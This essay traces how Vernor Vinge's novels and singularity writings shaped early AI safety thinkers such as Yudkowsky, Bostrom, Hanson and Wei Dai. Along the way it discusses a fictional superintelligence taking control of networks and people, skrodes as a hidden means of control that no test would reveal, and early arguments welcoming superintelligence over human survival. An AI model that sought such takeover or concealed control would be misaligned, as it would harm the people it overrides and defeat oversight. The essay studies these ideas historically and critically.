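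Vinge wrote these notes for himself and embedded them in his manuscript as he worked. Brad Templeton, in *eBook Publishing (Way too far ahead of the curve)*, recalls publishing them in 1993 in an electronic anthology of award nominees. By Meadows's estimate, they are about one and a half times as long as the novel, but many are cryptic or trivial, such as reminders about spelling. Vinge kept up the habit and told Publishers Weekly in *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011) that he was by then writing even more of them. The notes that Meadows describes are about making the story work, and none explains what the Blight wants. In one, Vinge reminds himself to explain that a galactic network would carry mostly text because bandwidth is scarce. In another, he worries that readers in 1992 won't believe that apparently unconnected computer systems could all fail together.

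### The Blight and later worries about AI

Much of the novel now reads like a warning about AI. The researchers run programs they don't understand because they hope for wealth and fame. They trust their precautions, and by the time they see the danger, the network is beyond their control. The skrodes match a later worry even more closely, that a useful system may contain a hidden means of control. Skroderiders had relied on them for billions of years. No test of ordinary behavior would have revealed the problem, because the skrodes worked perfectly until the Blight used them to control their riders.

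The Blight's motives fit the usual argument about AI risk less well. In that argument, a superintelligence needn't hate people to destroy them, because it may simply have another use for their planet or their atoms. The Blight seems to go out of its way to hurt them. One reader has argued that it must value doing horrifying things to thinking beings, since it does them even when that is much less efficient. The text gives this reading some support. The Net's experts call Class Two perversions explicitly malevolent, and the narrator says that nearly all other Powers have "better uses for their time than exterminating cockroaches in the wild".

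But the experts had put the Blight in the wrong class, so their description of that class is weak evidence about the Blight. Most of what the Blight does also makes sense as strategy. Old One is a possible rival, Relay is organizing the search for the Countermeasure, and captured populations can act for the Blight where it can't act at full strength itself. The prologue gives it one aim, to regain the "dominion of five billion years before" and this time to keep it. Vinge never tells us what the dominion is for, so cruelty could be its purpose or just a way of getting it.

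The Zones are a bigger obstacle to the comparison. Most Powers leave the Beyond alone partly because they can't function properly there, but a superintelligence on Earth would face no such barrier. matt.sh makes this point and adds that the heroes survive only because something greater than the Powers answers their signal. Anyone who reads the novel as a guide to AI risk has to leave out both the barrier and the rescue, without which the Blight would win.

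Another reader, who went back to Vinge's series in 2026, was struck instead by how much its lesser machines resemble today's language models. Several examples come from the companion novels. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), rulers use a virus to turn experts into obsessive "Focused" workers who translate, program and analyze data. Their mistakes reminded this reader of a language model's hallucinations. In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the rescued children have grown up relying on powerful "thinking tools" and can hardly cope with the ship's computer, which the Slow Zone has reduced to roughly the level of 2022. They think writing programs by hand is for small children and idiots, and they expect the machine to find a medical cure without experiments.

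Another reader replied that they remembered Vinge's AIs as more like agents, systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. The first reader partly agreed, but said that people now build agents out of language models, and that the similarity is mostly in the Slow Zone because the Powers are too inscrutable to compare with anything. The comparison with the children's dependence on their tools is convincing. The Focused are less similar because they are human beings under compulsion. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* itself, the translation programs work only between pairs of languages they have been trained on and lose quality with every extra step, whereas one current model can handle many languages. The programs that seize the frigate are closer to the agents described in the reply. They have less than human intelligence and race through the ship's systems trying to stop the jump.

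## Which people in AI safety read Vinge, and what did they take from him?

The best-documented case is Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work full time on AI safety. An author's note by Vinge, rather than either novel, set him on his course. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, told the story to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free them from aging and other human limits. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47, in the author's note about the story Campbell rejected, he read Vinge's sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

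Yudkowsky wrote that he published a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" a few months after reading the note. He announced that page on November 18, 1996, when he was 17, so he was writing the post from memory about two years later. Before reading page 47, he said, he had wanted to upload his mind, walk through his favorite fictional worlds and build a planet of his own.

### In a hurry

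In the 1996 announcement, Yudkowsky promised to stress "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. He also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Someone who can't know what such beings will do has no obvious reason to rush toward them, but Yudkowsky believed that "the Powers will be ethical", which he took to mean that he would survive and become one.

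By September 1998 he was less sure of surviving. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die while giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the singularity would hardly change if the odds of the various outcomes lay anywhere between 0 and 90 percent.

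Yudkowsky gave his reasons for building superintelligence at length in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), where he again quoted page 47 as the place he had first met the word "singularity". He drew a moral conclusion from Vinge's claim, arguing that people in every past age would have gotten the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the arguments they needed. He thought we were probably in the same position, so the sensible thing was to create minds that could find the arguments we lack. On the practical side, he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to lead to a short worldwide war, and thought humanity could only choose whether to make a superweapon or a superintelligence first. He preferred the superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. Waiting would also mean more deaths, since 150,000 people died every day, and all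 four of his grandparents were still alive.

The weak step is the assumption that knowing more leads to behaving better. A smarter mind may be better at working out what is right, but it won't act on the answer unless it cares about doing right. Yudkowsky had partly seen this by 2001, when he revised the text. He still thought a superintelligence would probably be highly ethical, but he no longer claimed to know that its ethics would include kindness or love. He had also begun to write about "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be good for people. Yet he still thought humanity's best chance was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

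### The critics of 1998

Bostrom had already objected to this step in the discussion of Vinge's idea that Hanson organized in 1998. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will adopt a worthy purpose. A superintelligence might want only to turn the matter of the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches", though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that. If its makers avoided serious mistakes, it would have and keep the values they gave it, so anyone trying to foresee the world after the singularity should ask what those values would be. Bostrom later made the idea that intelligence and goals are independent central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it is now a standard premise of AI safety.

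Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite position in the same discussion. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, and said "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". He called it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, even for safety, because the terms in the goal might change meaning. An AI told to serve humans, for example, could come to count robots as humans. He preferred an AI that held a goal only while its reasoning supported it, and he expected this AI to go inert if the reasoning went wrong. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", a date he described as a target and not a prediction.

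Hanson worried about how Vinge's claim affected Vinge's readers. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many smart people from thinking past a certain point. Fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Yudkowsky's page on the futility of discussing life after the singularity is a good example of what Hanson meant.

Hanson also doubted that smarter minds would make still smarter minds ever faster. People learn the most valuable things first, so later gains are harder to make. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and computers had made chip engineers far more capable without speeding up progress in chips, because chips also became harder to design. A single gain in intelligence should make the economy larger once, but it need not make it grow faster forever.

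Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that much smarter AI would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and had not yet built anything smarter. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

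Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it with a simple model of an AI that rewrites its own program. The AI has a certain amount of computing power. Its efficiency determines how much intelligence it gets from that power, and its intelligence determines how well it can improve its efficiency. Each gain in intelligence therefore leads to another. If every gain is *r* times the one before, a first gain of 1 grows to a total of

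1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

when *r* is below 1, and the AI stalls until it gets better hardware. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky described the same threshold in words and called it the "Transcend Point".

He guessed that an AI would stall below human level, at a point where it could tune its program but did not understand the overall design, and would then quickly pass human level without stopping. An AI with human understanding would also have a machine's speed. He compared it to a Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue examined a million moves. But he conceded several times that More could be right. In the model, the outcome depends on the size of *r*, which the model does not determine.

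### Stopping

Yudkowsky changed his mind around the end of 2002. He had come to see that a person could do everything they were supposed to do and, as he put it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), "Nature was still allowed to kill you". A good argument that a plan was the best available was no protection if the plan failed. He realized that he "hadn't been updating" for six years, since roughly the time of his first web page, and he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

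The new policy had an obvious drawback. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied to the essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to finish first and might have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He thought researchers would see what the problem required only if they stopped thinking about their rivals.

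Vinge warned in his 1993 essay that a superintelligence would not be our tool. By 1998 Yudkowsky knew the essay's forecast and agreed with its dates, but he seems to have taken the warning seriously only later, after first sharing Vinge's excitement.

### Words from the novel

By 1998 Yudkowsky also knew both novels. *Singularity Analysis* lists ways superintelligences and ordinary people might share a world, many labeled with the science fiction they resemble. In one, superintelligences quickly escape our universe and leave the earth alone. He gave this a moderate probability and summed it up as *Marooned in Realtime*, possibly "with some interesting toys added". He rated the Zones of Thought implausible outside fiction, though he admired their audacity and invented an explanation for them. The Zones might be a single enormous mind that uses up some ingredient of thought near the galaxy's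 core, so nobody else there can think.

In this passage Yudkowsky uses "Powers" and "Transcend" for Vinge's own beings and their region of the galaxy. Elsewhere he uses the same words for the real superintelligences he expected and the process that would create them. He doesn't say where he got the words, but he almost certainly took them from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He did not adopt Vinge's view of the Powers, however, since nobody in the novel's Beyond would assume they were ethical. He ranked the novel below Vinge's earlier *True Names*, writing in 2000 that it "flashes future shock" while *True Names* "carries the deep magic".

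One reader has guessed that if Yudkowsky had first encountered the singularity in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he would have arrived at Friendly AI several years earlier. The Blight makes this guess attractive, but evidence from 1998 counts against it. Yudkowsky knew the Blight well enough that year to speculate about how it killed Old One, and he still sided with the Powers. Reading the book first might have made a difference, since people can be more open to their first book on a subject than to their second, but nobody can check that now.

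Yudkowsky's most famous borrowing from Vinge is the word "godshatter", in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, godshatter is what a dying Power leaves in Pham's mind. The essay, which does not name Vinge, uses the word for human desires, with evolution as the god that left these fragments.

Natural selection favors genes only for the number of copies they leave. In principle, an animal could want only to leave copies of its genes and work out everything else. It would need no sense of taste, because it would eat knowing that starving animals have no descendants. But it would need to know a great deal of biology, some of which humans have learned only in the last century. Animals needed more immediate rewards long before any brain could plan so far ahead. An apple tastes good, so an animal eats it without having to know that the sugar will become fat, that the fat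 will get it through the winter, and that it will then mate in spring.

When our ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to pursue the rewards they already had. Evolution did not replace these rewards with the goal behind them, which would have meant rebuilding the brain. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." So people eat candy, have sex with birth control and listen to Bach, whether or not any of it leads to more children.

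If this is right, anyone who wants an AI to respect human values has to write a long list of them. The one simple goal behind the list is reproduction, which hardly anybody would want a machine to pursue. Evolution's history is also discouraging for people who train AI by rewarding it, because evolution selected for reproduction for hundreds of millions of years and produced minds that want other things. The theory came from evolutionary biology and doesn't depend on Vinge, who supplied a vivid word for it.

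The argument leaves open how much of the list matters. Wei Dai, another reader of Vinge, took up this question in a 2010 post that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarizes. Dai accepted that human values have many separate parts but pointed out that most of them don't grow with the resources available. A person can enjoy only so many good meals, for example, even with the resources of many galaxies. The few parts that do keep growing could come to dominate the future. If total value is the sum of the parts, a superintelligence with only those few might achieve nearly everything people value.

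### Readers of the novels

Dai is a cryptographer who in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital cash scheme that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. In *the Blight not evil?*, Dai (2001) told the Extropians he was shocked by an Amazon reviewer who doubted that the Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep* was evil. He suspected that in some social circles people compete to be the most skeptical of common beliefs and the most tolerant of foreign ones, until they can no longer condemn anything.

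Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the same list, replied that one could judge the characters by whether they promoted the happiness and growth of others. The Blight used other beings as expendable tools on a vast scale, and the Countermeasure did this far less. But Sandberg thought nobody in the book was wholly good or wholly evil. Dai asked what the Countermeasure should have done to be wholly good, and what more the Blight could have done to be wholly evil. These posts came within days of a thread Dai had started on relativism. Dai was using the novel as a test case in an argument about ethics, and did not mention the danger of AI.

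Dai had written to the list about "tunneling through the Singularity" as early as 1997. From 2002 he posted about the stability of an AI's goals on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, and in 2009 he introduced updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong. In this theory, an agent chooses the best policy for responding to what it may learn, instead of making a new decision each time it learns something. On his homepage, Dai lists AI safety and the singularity under the same heading as decision theory. This order of events is consistent with Vinge having influenced Dai, but also with Dai having taken up these subjects because people were already discussing them on the mailing lists he joined.

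More writes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he read *True Names* in 1987, *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* in February 1993. He admired the long time scale of *Marooned in Realtime* and thought the Zones a clever way around the problem of writing about superintelligence. He had read both novels by the time he took part in Hanson's discussion, where he predicted a surge. He called the singularity a "wonderful plot device" there but doubted that it described our future, a far calmer conclusion than Yudkowsky reached after reading much the same books.

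When Vinge died in March 2024, readers on LessWrong described his influence on them. One called reading *A Fire Upon the Deep* "literally life-changing", praised Vinge for urging people so early to think about how society should approach the singularity, and lamented that the world had largely wasted the opportunity. This is the strongest testimony for either novel, but the praise fits Vinge's 1993 essay at least as well, since the essay discusses strategy openly and the novel does not. Someone who read both may not be able to separate their influence. Another reader counted Vinge among the great influences on their path to rationality, without naming a book.

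People writing about an author who has just died are likely to be generous, but people in AI safety have also been under pressure to play down Vinge's fiction. A reader of one history of AI risk asked its author to call Vinge a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because many people dismissed AI risk as science fiction. The author made the change. Researchers who want to be taken seriously have a reason to cite Vinge's NASA symposium paper and not mention his novels.

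### A test for superior beings

The longest of the 2024 tributes describes a talk Vinge gave around 2009 at San Diego State University to little more than a dozen people. He had become interested in how people could tell good superior beings from bad ones, which theologians have usually thought nearly impossible. Judging these beings by their results is little help to someone who must decide beforehand whether to trust them. Vinge suggested that bad ones nearly always try to draw you deeper into their influence, while good ones send you away better able to manage on your own.

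One reader of the tribute first called the idea profound. After talking to a friend, the reader doubted it, because children and lovers also draw people in and aren't evil. Others suggested narrowing the rule to things that keep people reacting without thinking, such as slot machines and TikTok.

The skrodes in Vinge's own novel are a harder case for his test. Their maker left the Skroderiders alone for billions of years, so by the test it was a good being. The Countermeasure grew into Pham's body, and he died. The test may still help with a product that needs its users' attention every day, but a patient enemy could pass it.

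### Did the fiction encourage the builders?

Some readers think books like Vinge's did harm. One has argued that many people finished *A Fire Upon the Deep* and similar warnings and decided to build the "Torment Nexus", which in an internet joke is a technology that a company proudly creates after a novel warned against it. The same reader wrote that this fiction was partly responsible for the groups of almost messianic believers in the singularity in the 2000s.

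The believers existed, and Yudkowsky was one of them for several years. He wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, and he said Vinge had given him the idea. But he got it from page 47, which describes a limit on understanding and doesn't warn of a monster. The charge would be far more serious if it applied to the founders of today's leading AI companies, but the reader who made it named none of them.

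Vinge's remarks outside his fiction may have encouraged people building AI more than the Blight did. In a 1997 interview, which More reprints in part, the artist Natasha Vita-More asked him whether people should push for the singularity or try to prevent it. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent it if it was possible, because the technology would give whoever developed it an immediate and enormous advantage, and countries that banned it and people who abstained would lose. But he didn't recommend a government crash program, because he thought many independent researchers would make better progress.
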